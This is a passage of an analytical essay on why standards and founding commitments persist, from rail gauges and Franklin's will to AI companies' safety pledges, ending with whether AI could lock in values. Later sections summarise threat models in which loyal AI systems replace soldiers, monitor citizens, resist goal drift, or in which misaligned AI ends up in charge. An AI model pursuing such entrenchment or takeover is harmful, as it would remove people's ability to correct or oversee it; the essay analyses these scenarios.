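The American South was the last big holdout. Most of its track was 5 feet wide, so workers at the border lifted each car and swapped its wheels for a set of the other gauge. This was slow, and the mismatched cars damaged the track and could tip on curves.

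A railway in the interior of the region that converted alone would have cut itself off from its southern neighbours without reaching the northern network, while one at the edge would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its line to the other. The southern railways therefore had to convert together, and they could arrange this through an existing price-fixing cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association. Its members agreed on a date, stopped their trains on 31 May 1886, and moved one rail inwards along 13,000 miles of track over the next 36 hours.

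Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, estimates that the gauge conversion cost at least $1.2 million in total, about $31 million in 2019 money. One small railway's conversion cost about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it would have paid for itself in under two years. The main obstacle was coordination, since any of these companies would have gained from a general conversion much earlier.

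Gross used the cartel's records to measure the effects on 52 routes from northern ports. He compared rail traffic with steamship traffic, because steamships never crossed a break in gauge. He also compared short routes with long ones, because a fixed delay at the break matters more on a short trip. The railways' share rose from 40 to 56 percent on the shorter routes and did not change significantly on the longer ones. Total shipments and prices stayed the same.

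The railways thus took business from the steamships and kept the savings. Gross argues that a cartel could recover the cost of conversion because it did not have to compete on price, and that without a cartel or mergers the conversion might not have happened when it did or on that scale. Other American regions converted without this cartel, mostly in smaller steps, so the cartel was helpful but probably not essential. The episode also shows a risk of relying on a powerful coordinator, since shippers got better connections but not lower rates.

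### Sweden, Japan and the internet

Sweden had driven on the left since the 1730s. Its neighbours Norway and Finland drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 percent of voters chose to keep left, but Parliament ordered the change anyway in 1963. Early on 3 September 1967, drivers stopped, crossed to the other side of the road and waited for the signal to go, which took ten minutes in all. The change cost about 600 million kronor. Road deaths fell at first, probably because people drove more carefully, but returned to their earlier level in about two years.

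Japan has never made a comparable switch in its electricity supply. In the 1890s a Tokyo company bought German generators that ran at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and an Osaka company bought American generators that ran at 60. The east and west still use different frequencies. After the earthquake and tsunami of 2011 shut down power stations in the east, the stations that convert one frequency to the other could carry only about 1 gigawatt, and the Tokyo region had rolling blackouts while the west had power to spare. A government panel estimated that switching to a single frequency would cost the power companies alone about 10 trillion yen, and Japan chose to build more converters instead.

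The internet has had one fast change of protocol and one slow one. On 1 January 1983 the American defence department required every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, to adopt the protocols that the internet still uses. The network had only a few hundred computers, and the department could disconnect any that did not switch. One of those protocols, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers saw that these would run out and published a successor, IPv6, in 1995, with more addresses than anyone is likely to need.

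Thirty years later, in 2025, a little under half of Google's users reached it over IPv6. An IPv6-only device cannot communicate directly with an IPv4-only one, so early adopters had to run both protocols and gained little until others followed. Network operators also made the address shortage tolerable by having many devices share one IPv4 address. No one has the authority to set a date for switching off IPv4.

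### When standards give way

| Standard | Age | Replaced? | Cost of switching | Who could order it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QWERTY | About 150 years | No | About 100 hours per typist | Nobody |
| Stephenson's gauge | Almost 200 years | No | Unknown, but very large | Each government or railway, for its own track |
| Great Western's 7-foot gauge | Over 50 years | Yes, by 1892 | Not known | The company |
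| Southern US 5-foot gauge | About 55 years | Yes, in 1886 | At least $1.2 million | Cartel members, jointly |
| Spanish broad gauge | About 180 years | Only on high-speed lines | About $5 billion | The government |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | Over 230 years | Yes, in 1967 | About 600 million kronor | Parliament |
| Japan's two frequencies | About 130 years | No | About 10 trillion yen | The government, in principle |
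| IPv4 | 45 years | Partly | Spread over millions of networks | Nobody |

These are famous cases, chosen partly because something unusual happened in them, so we can't use the table to estimate the odds that a new standard will last. It does suggest what makes switching possible. In every completed switch, somebody could set a date or timetable for all the equipment affected. Authority was not enough in Japan, because the cost was too high. Age mattered less than the amount of equipment in use. Sweden's rule was replaced in a morning even though it was the oldest in the table, and IPv4, the youngest, is still in use.

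A new standard did not have to be much better than the old one to replace it. Driving on the right is no better in itself than driving on the left, and the southern railways may have given up a slightly better gauge for a slightly worse one. The railways switched because their neighbours used the other gauge. A rival without an established network of users has to be far better, and Dvorak's advantage of a few percent was much too small.

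Adapters seem to preserve an old standard when they make a split between standards easier to live with, as wheel-swapping hoists, frequency converters and shared internet addresses did. They seem to undermine it when they let each user adopt the new standard while keeping the old. Third rails that let track carry a second gauge, and computers that run both protocols, allowed people to change gradually in this way, without waiting for everyone else.

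The most encouraging finding for early leverage is that standards become more expensive to change as installed equipment grows. The Dutch could change their railway gauge in the 1850s for far less than it would cost Spain now. But in 1886, 50 years after the first tracks in the American South, the region's railway managers chose a gauge that has lasted longer than the one its founders chose.

### Indifference and values

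Standards like these last partly because hardly anyone cares which one is adopted. David's simplified model assumes that typewriter buyers had no preference between layouts and only wanted to find typists who could use the machines. A government can replace such a standard, as Sweden's did, without taking anything of lasting value from anyone.

The treatment of sentient beings matters a great deal, both to those beings and to the people who profit from them. Neighbouring countries also have little need for the same rules. One country can ban cages for hens while the next allows them without the disruption that mismatched rail gauges cause, although cheaper eggs may be imported from the country that allows cages. The need for compatibility that kept QWERTY in place would therefore do little to protect an animal welfare law.

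Someone who wants a protection to last might build it into a technical standard that people will keep for other reasons. But when the southern railways converted, they set their rails 4 feet 9 inches apart instead of 4 feet 8½ inches, because the Pennsylvania Railroad used the wider spacing and trains could run on either. This suggests that users have to keep only the parts of a standard that their equipment needs to work together, so they could drop a burdensome protection and keep the rest.

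## Organisational records: founding commitments of firms and AI developers

Sociologists have argued that many of founders' choices last in firms, although they might be expected to disappear faster there than on railways, since a company can change its own rules without waiting for anyone else to change theirs. If the sociologists are right, people who want to influence AI for a long time have a reason to get their commitments into AI companies early.

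### Imprinting

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe made the classic argument that the society around a new organisation shapes its structure, which then often survives attempts to change it (summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*). Researchers now call this imprinting. Stinchcombe suggested that an old structure may last because it is still the most efficient, because traditions and vested interests protect it, or because the organisation has no serious competitors. If it lasts because it is efficient, the founders deserve little credit, since other founders would probably have ended up with the same structure.

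James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied whether individual founders have a similar lasting effect. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, they began with 100 high-tech firms in Silicon Valley in 1994 and added 75 in 1995, deliberately including more large and young firms than a random sample would. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* gives the number of firms they tracked as 167.

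The researchers asked founders how they had planned to manage people. As Baron, Burton and Hannan, in *The Road Taken*, explain, the answers varied along three dimensions, which cover why employees stay, how managers coordinate their work and how the firm chooses recruits. Five combinations were common enough to name:

| Blueprint | Why people stay | Coordination | Basis for hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
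| Star | Challenging work | Professional independence | Long-term potential |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Peers and culture | Skills |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Peers and culture | Fit with the company |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Formal procedures | Skills |
| Autocracy | Money | Direct supervision | Skills |

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that firms that changed their blueprint lost more employees, and that the departures hurt the firms' later performance. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that changing the blueprint disrupts a young firm even more than replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider. A founder's choice can therefore gain defenders by attracting employees who like it and may leave if it changes.

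Part of this effect may come from firms that were already in trouble. Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors during a financial crunch. Suppose 20 of 100 firms are in trouble, and half of these fail, compared with a tenth of the healthy firms. If ten troubled firms and ten healthy ones change their blueprint, and the change has no effect on survival, 30 percent of the firms that changed will fail, compared with 15 percent of the others.

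These results also measure how much changing a blueprint harms a firm, not how long blueprints last. Most of the firms were less than ten years old, so the study provides little evidence about whether a founder's choices survive for generations.

### Franklin's two centuries

Benjamin Franklin tried to influence the distant future through his will. In 1789, the year before he died, he added a codicil that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He funded this by cancelling a £2,000 gift for making the Schuylkill River navigable, according to *Ben's Life and Will*. The cities were to lend the money to young married tradesmen at 5 percent interest. Loans from two friends had helped Franklin start his own career as a printer (Billy Penn, 2023). After 100 years, each city would spend most of its fund on public works and leave the rest to grow for another century.

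*Ben Franklin Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) reports that Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after the first century, which is roughly what £1,000 becomes at 5 percent a year (1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131,500). He expected the £31,000 left in each fund to grow to about £4.06 million by the end of the second.

Both funds fell well short of Franklin's predictions. Boston's was three times as large as Philadelphia's in 1890 and twice as large in 1990, according to BenefitsPRO (2017), which quotes a Boston banker who credited his city with "keeping the politicians out". Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* gives Boston's final total as about $4.5 million. Franklin had predicted about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day, so Boston reached about a quarter of that and Philadelphia about an eighth. Slightly lower returns compound into a large shortfall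 over such periods, and at 4 percent instead of 5, £1,000 grows to only about £50,000 in a century.

The payments Franklin scheduled continued after the loans had ended. He had limited the loans to tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship, and apprentices became scarce as factories replaced workshops. Philadelphia's first payment helped create a science museum, and The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* describes a second gift of $850,000 that supported an expansion with an IMAX cinema. In Boston, a technical college and the state's attorney general fought over the money in court. The college won all of it in 1994, according to Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*.

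Franklin's smaller gift to Boston kept its purpose better than the loans did. He left £100 to buy silver medals for outstanding students, and the schools have awarded them since 1793. Boston still has outstanding students, but it has few of the young tradesmen fresh from an apprenticeship whom the loans were meant to help.

### OpenAI and Google

Sam Altman and his co-founders started OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, and said they wanted to work free of any need to make a financial return. In March 2019 they added a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. On 28 October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders, and dropped the cap. Microsoft received a 27 percent stake (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and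 grants Microsoft a 27% stake*), and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent.

In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, board chair Taylor justified the change as a way to raise the capital OpenAI's mission required. OpenAI maintains that it is still a non-profit with the same mission, because the foundation controls the business.

The non-profit's control nearly ended too, when the board proposed in December 2024 that the new corporation should run the business itself. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the non-profit would stay in charge, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the change. Outside enforcers therefore helped preserve a founding commitment that the board had been ready to drop.

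Formal control may give a board little power in a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the board had de jure power, but the employees and investors had more de facto power.

Google's AI Principles began with a staff protest in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google did not renew the contract, and in June it published the principles, which ruled out using AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed those exclusions, as EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, according to The Star's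 *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025). They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security, among other aims. Any rival could give the same reason for dropping its own pledge.

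### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In May 2025 Anthropic acted on the policy by activating the stricter safeguards it required for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons.

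Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined those requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent.

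Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this had not yet happened. The argument resembles the minimum-effort game, in which one player's low effort makes high effort pointless for everyone else. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

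The research organisation GovAI's assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments Anthropic would not follow. But it also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The timing shows a weakness of promises that apply only under future conditions. A company gives up little by making such a promise while the condition is remote, and has most reason to revise it as the condition approaches. Since October 2024 the policy had required stronger safeguards for AI that could significantly advance AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told American regulators it had met a threshold of this kind, based on what it expected from future models. The unconditional pledge had ended less than nine months earlier,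 and Anthropic had said publicly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

Anthropic then slowed down, though it was not obliged to. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delay shows that a company can be more cautious than its written policy requires, but nothing obliges it to do the same next time.

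Amodei's essay also describes a mechanism close to the Stanford researchers'. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice there, which gives rivals a reason to copy the practice. Such employees might also make a practice harder to abandon, but they did not prevent the change in February.

Some of the company's newer commitments have held so far. In Version 3.0, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models, and it published another *Risk Report* in August (Anthropic 2026). In February it also set a goal of being at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, by its own assessment. Neither commitment required it to give up a product or fall behind a competitor.

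### How long the commitments lasted

| Commitment | Start | End or latest confirmation | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI has no profit-making arm | December 2015 | Ended March 2019 | 3 years 3 months |
| OpenAI caps investors' returns | March 2019 | Ended October 2025 | 6 years 7 months |
| A non-profit controls OpenAI | December 2015 | Kept in October 2025 | Almost 10 years so far |
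| Google rules out weapons | June 2018 | Ended February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| Anthropic defines tests for the next safety level in advance | September 2023 | Ended March 2025 | 1 year 6 months |
| Anthropic will not proceed without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | Ended February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Anthropic publishes regular risk reports | February 2026 | Kept in August 2026 | 6 months so far |

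Much the same people led these companies when they made their commitments and when they changed them. Sundar Pichai led Google when it made the weapons pledge and when it dropped it, Amodei led Anthropic throughout, and Altman was a founder of OpenAI. The founders or their contemporaries changed their own commitments within seven years, mostly citing competition or the need for capital, whereas in the histories of constitutions and religions, later generations often undid the founders' work.

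We cannot tell from these cases how quickly AI companies usually abandon their commitments. The table has five endings in about 31 combined years, or 16 percent a year, which would imply a half-life of just over four years. But broken promises make news more often than kept ones, so the table may have missed some that were kept. Adding ten promises kept for five years each would lower the rate to 6 percent and raise the half-life to 11 years. The seven rows also come from only three companies, which faced the same competition for money and customers.

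Partisans also choose their examples. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi discusses a critic's list of Anthropic's retreats, including version 3.0, and Amodei's list of its costly stands, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Even if both lists are accurate, they don't show how often the company keeps its commitments.

The count also depends on how one defines a single commitment. By the rule that Elkins and colleagues apply to constitutions, Anthropic's 2023 policy is still in force, even though its central pledge is gone, because the board approved the changes under the policy's own procedure. A fair estimate would start from a complete list of promises made on one date. For example, sixteen companies signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and researchers could follow all sixteen.

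### Rules for models and their users

Companies revise their detailed rules more often than their founding promises. Anthropic's scaling policy went through nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in May 2024 and had revised it at least four times by the end of 2025. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Frequent revision can correct mistakes, but it also gives a company many opportunities to remove a protection.

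In October 2026, in its first usage policy revision in over a year, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The ban applies only in extreme cases, and Anthropic enforces it mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. The company had said in 2025 that it was highly uncertain whether its models had any moral status. The rule is part of a private company's terms of use, so Anthropic can remove it at the next revision, though advocates for artificial minds may welcome it as an early precedent.

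## Can historical persistence be carried over to an AI transition?

Some people cite the American Constitution as evidence that founding choices last, and conclude that early choices about AI will last too. Others point out that almost everything people have founded has since changed or disappeared, and expect the same of early choices about AI.

An analogy between historical persistence and an AI transition holds only if the causes of that persistence also operate during the transition. The American Constitution has lasted partly because judges have reinterpreted it and citizens expect each other to obey it. A safety policy that an AI company can rewrite at a board meeting has neither support. The analogy must also start from the typical founding rather than a famous survivor, and half of national constitutions last no more than about 19 years.

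The argument from past change has a similar weakness. Constitutions ended because presidents wanted another term, officers staged coups and armies invaded. Values faded because parents died and their children learned from other people. An accurate record of smallpox deaths in 1750 can't be used to predict smallpox deaths today, because the disease has been eradicated. If AI removes the causes of political and cultural change, past rates of change won't predict future ones either.

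### Four causes that AI might remove

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask in *AGI and Lock-in* why past governments were unstable. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

| Cause of past change | How AI might remove it | What this assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intervention | One institution governs the whole world | The great powers agree to it, or one of them overpowers the rest |
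| Ageing and death | AI systems that never age run the government, or medicine stops human ageing | The AI systems keep their original goals |
| New technology | A dominant power controls or adopts each invention until nothing major is left to invent | No invention helps a weak rival enough to overtake it |
| Rebellion | AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders | The AI systems are reliably loyal |

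Outsiders can destabilise a state without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns before an American fleet arrived in 1853 and frightened its government into rearming. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders to destabilise it. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that technology has only recently made one possible, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence that none will form.

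The evidence about ageing is mixed. Caplan thinks the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have held power for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because something else would soon have removed him.

New technologies have often favored new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at "technological maturity", when people or AI systems have invented everything important. It could end sooner if one power led by so much that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

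Rebellions usually succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or let them happen. A government with loyal AI systems would not need those people, and could also assign an AI system to watch each citizen. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year per person watched. That was far too expensive, but if the price fell tenfold every decade, the yearly cost per person would be under $900 after 20 years.

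Removing some of these causes would extend an institution's life much less than removing all of them. Suppose each of the four contributes equally to the 3.6 percent yearly risk that matches a 19-year half-life. Removing three would lower the risk to 0.9 percent a year and raise the half-life to about 77 years. For an institution to last a million years, every cause would have to be far weaker than it has been historically.

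### How an AI system could keep its goals

The proposed AI government must also avoid changing from within. Computers can copy a stored goal almost perfectly, but a system that learns about the world might come to interpret the goal differently. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests frequently restarting AI systems from a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and having many copies vote on difficult decisions.

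Voting works well against random errors. If each copy gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But copies of the same system may all make the same mistake, and then voting doesn't help. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They suggest that a very cautious institution could forbid philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress, so that its AI systems never encountered a question that might change their goals.

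Some of these methods could cause suffering. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also matter morally. An advocate for artificial minds who used such a system to protect them permanently might harm the minds that run it.

### What is feasible and what is likely

*AGI and Lock-in* assesses what would be feasible, not what will probably happen. It argues that, more likely than not, a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. Whether anyone will build such a society depends on solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), on one institution becoming dominant, and on that institution wanting to make its values permanent.

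Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that researchers solve alignment well enough, a 30 percent chance that a dominant institution then appears, and a 40 percent chance that it tries to make its values permanent. The chance of all three is about 8 percent. These figures are invented, and someone could reasonably choose much higher or lower ones.

Two points in the paper suggest that the conditions are less demanding than they look. Alignment would be easier for a dominant institution, which could ban rival AI systems and so use safe but inefficient methods. Values might also settle without anyone planning it if technology stopped advancing and people stopped dying. Even if alignment failed completely, history would probably not carry on as before, because according to the paper, misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge.

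History offers good evidence that people will want to entrench their values. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill lists rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, from Pope Innocent III, who launched a crusade against the Cathars, to the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. But in several of his examples, the attempt failed. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

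### The roulette wheel and lock-in by stages

MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that past change must continue, because it shows that a long period of unpredictable change can end. But a roulette ball stops because of friction, so the comparison doesn't show that history will settle unless something similar is slowing historical change.

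MacAskill proposes several mechanisms that could make values or regimes persist. A future Stalin could copy his own mind and fill the army and the government with the copies. Rulers could design new beings, and perhaps their own children, to share their values, and would have little need to spy on a population that could never want to rebel. Believers could alter their own minds so that no evidence would shake their faith. Groups that settled other star systems might hold them indefinitely if the systems were easier to defend than to attack. He concedes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, ended when attackers found new weapons, so this last mechanism works only if weapons technology stops changing or keeps favouring defence.

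*AGI and Lock-in* argues more generally that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability is about 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99.99 percent after 10,000. This suggests that lock-in will happen at some point, but it does not support acting now, because if lock-in is 1,000 years away, today's choices must first survive 1,000 years of ordinary history.

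MacAskill gives a reason to think lock-in could begin much sooner. A government that can keep power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone had built the technology for permanent rule.

A government's chance of lasting depends on whether each period is safer than the last. If the periods keep doubling in length, 17 of them cover just over a million years. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, a government has about a 17 percent chance of surviving all 17, and will fall eventually if the process continues. If the risk of failure starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of surviving forever. MacAskill's argument depends on risk falling in this second way, but the record of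 old constitutions does not show it falling that quickly.

He is not confident that these events will happen. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Doubts about stability

Some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is underdeveloped. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his own argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he explains that technology could plausibly eliminate ageing, natural disasters and a government's inability to monitor its people, but is less likely to eliminate competition between societies, so even an internally stable government could still be attacked by another.

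Karnofsky also writes that competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, or if the great powers divided up the galaxy by treaty. If competition continues, the result might still be predictable, because the most ambitious and aggressive beings would come to control most resources. That would be bad for anyone hoping to establish kinder values early, since competition would remove values that reduced a society's power, regardless of who founded it.

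The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality would not make a mind's values stable. He notes that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan either, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can be copied forever, but programmers keep changing it, and it tends to stop working as the systems around it change. The examples of firms, cities and nations don't refute the proposal to restore AI systems from stored copies, because no city can restart from its original citizens. Software is a bigger problem for the proposal, because an institution that keeps restoring its original AI systems must either update them to keep them working, which could alter their values, or stop the world around them from changing.

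Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent bad lock-in could cause it. MacAskill would like humanity to spend perhaps many centuries settling its moral disagreements before it takes irreversible steps. Hanson thinks any authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could lock in its own values instead.

Eric Schliesser, on Crooked Timber, questions whether values are unusually open to change now, noting that MacAskill gives no measure of how malleable a society is and elsewhere describes the modern world as culturally homogeneous. Schliesser also argues that the case for AI lock-in depends on something close to world peace, because in the scenario in *AGI and Lock-in*, most of the world's military and economic powers agree to set up a single institution. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, but conquest or a decisive technological lead could produce a dominant institution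 without one.

### Doubts about direction

Advocates can make use of a stable future only if people can tell in advance which choices would make it better. Critics accept that immortality, for example, could have very lasting effects, but object that MacAskill offers no evidence about whether those effects would be good. An immortal ruler might preserve cruel views for a million years or live long enough to learn from his mistakes.

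A commenter on Crooked Timber argues that strict human control might prevent an AI system from killing everyone, but would also give governments a powerful weapon. The commenter compares planning for the distant future to a ruler in the year 1000 trying to increase human happiness in our time.

The objection is strong, but it applies to some choices more than others. MacAskill argues plausibly that a global dictatorship is likely to be worse than average because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic. It is much harder to say whether a particular rule about artificial minds, written before anyone knows whether they can suffer, would help those minds in a world run by AI.

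The speed of the transition could also weaken inherited values. In Rogers's model, copying one's elders helps only if conditions change slowly, and Giuliano and Nunn's disputed climate research suggests that tradition weakens where conditions are unstable. If AI changes how people work and live several times within one lifetime, young people will have less reason to copy their elders. Values that developers build directly into AI systems would be less affected, although developers may also keep changing those values as conditions change.

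### Feedback between language models and their users

AI could also entrench beliefs without any dominant institution. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a loop in which language models learn people's opinions and then repeat them back. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and they are mainly concerned with false beliefs.

In one mathematical model, many people estimate a quantity from their own imperfect observations, and all consult the same language model. The language model learns from their opinions and treats each one as new evidence. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it. Everyone therefore counts the same evidence more than once.

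The result depends on how much users and the language model trust each other. Suppose there are 100 users, and each side gives the other's opinion a tenth of its stated weight. If every user has 1 unit of confidence in a belief, the model gains 100 × 0.1, or 10 units, and passes 10 × 0.1, or 1 unit, back to each user. The amount returned grows with every round if both trust levels are 0.12, since each user first gets back 1.44 units, and shrinks toward zero if both are 0.08, since each user first gets back 0.64 units.

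The threshold is therefore where the number of users multiplied by the two trust levels equals 1. Below it, the group eventually finds the right answer, but above it, the echoes grow faster than new observations can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Early errors have the most influence because they have the longest time to echo, much as early draws do in the urn. A user base of millions does not guarantee this outcome, because users can check facts for themselves and, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

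The researchers then used a small language model to simulate 100 people and the authority those people consulted. On four controversial topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the simulated people converged on a position near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans because the same model generated every response, and its biases may have caused much of the agreement.

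Their evidence from real users is more relevant but less clear. They analysed about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT, measuring the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

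Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred, and call their evidence preliminary. A new version might change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe, and a year is too short to show that a belief has become hard to dislodge. If the loop is real, developers could use it to influence many people's values at once, but it could also entrench an early accident.

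### Years, generations or replacements

Applying historical rates of persistence to AI also requires choosing a unit of time. Researchers measure the survival of constitutions in years and the inheritance of values in human generations, but new AI systems replace old ones much faster than one human generation replaces another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 had led its index of language model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

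A forecast can change greatly depending on whether persistence is measured in years or in generations. Among migrants' descendants in the United States, inherited trust had a half-life of a little under four generations, or about 90 years. If a value faded as much with each new leading model as trust did with each generation, half of it would be gone in about six months.

Neither figure is a sensible forecast for AI, because successive leading models are not related like parent and child. A new leading model often comes from a different company, which never tried to pass on its rival's values. A company that replaces its own model might keep nearly all of the old model's values by training the new one on the same written principles, or it could change them completely in one step.

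The right unit for measuring persistence depends on what would cause the change. If developers reconsider a model's values whenever they train a new one, the natural unit is the model replacement. Company policies seem to change more slowly, since Anthropic's unconditional safety pledge lasted 29 months while the leading model changed many times. Changes to laws may depend more on elections and politicians' careers, which still run in years.

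AI could also speed up political change. Wars and shifts of power result largely from social and technological change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if AI systems that think much faster than people drove that change, a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. If political change sped up tenfold, a 19-year half-life would shrink to 1.9 years. But faster change could also make lock-in more likely, because people in power would need much more stable institutions just to keep their positions for life, or even to survive.

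### A mixture of two futures

One can combine the historical record with the possibility of AI-enforced stability by giving each a probability. Suppose an early choice about AI has a 90 percent chance of lasting like a national constitution, with a 19-year half-life, and a 10 percent chance of lasting forever. Its chance of surviving t years is then 0.9 × 0.5^(t/19) + 0.1.

| Years | Chance of surviving with ordinary decay | Chance of surviving without decay | Total |
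| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| 50 | 14.5% | 10% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 10% | 12.3% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 10% | 10.06% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 10% | 10% |

The possibility of ordinary decay contributes most of the estimated chance of survival in the first few decades but practically none after 200 years, so better historical data would barely change the long-run estimate. If the ordinary half-life were 190 years instead of 19, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would rise only from 10 percent to about 12 percent. By contrast, if the chance of no decay were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the chance of lasting 1,000 years would fall to about 1 percent.

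History provides very little evidence about that 10 percent, because no human institution is old enough to show that it will never decay, and none has had AI systems to enforce its rules. Assuming no decay is also extreme. If the supposedly permanent institution had even a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, the total would fall below 4 percent after 1,000 years and to almost nothing after 10,000.

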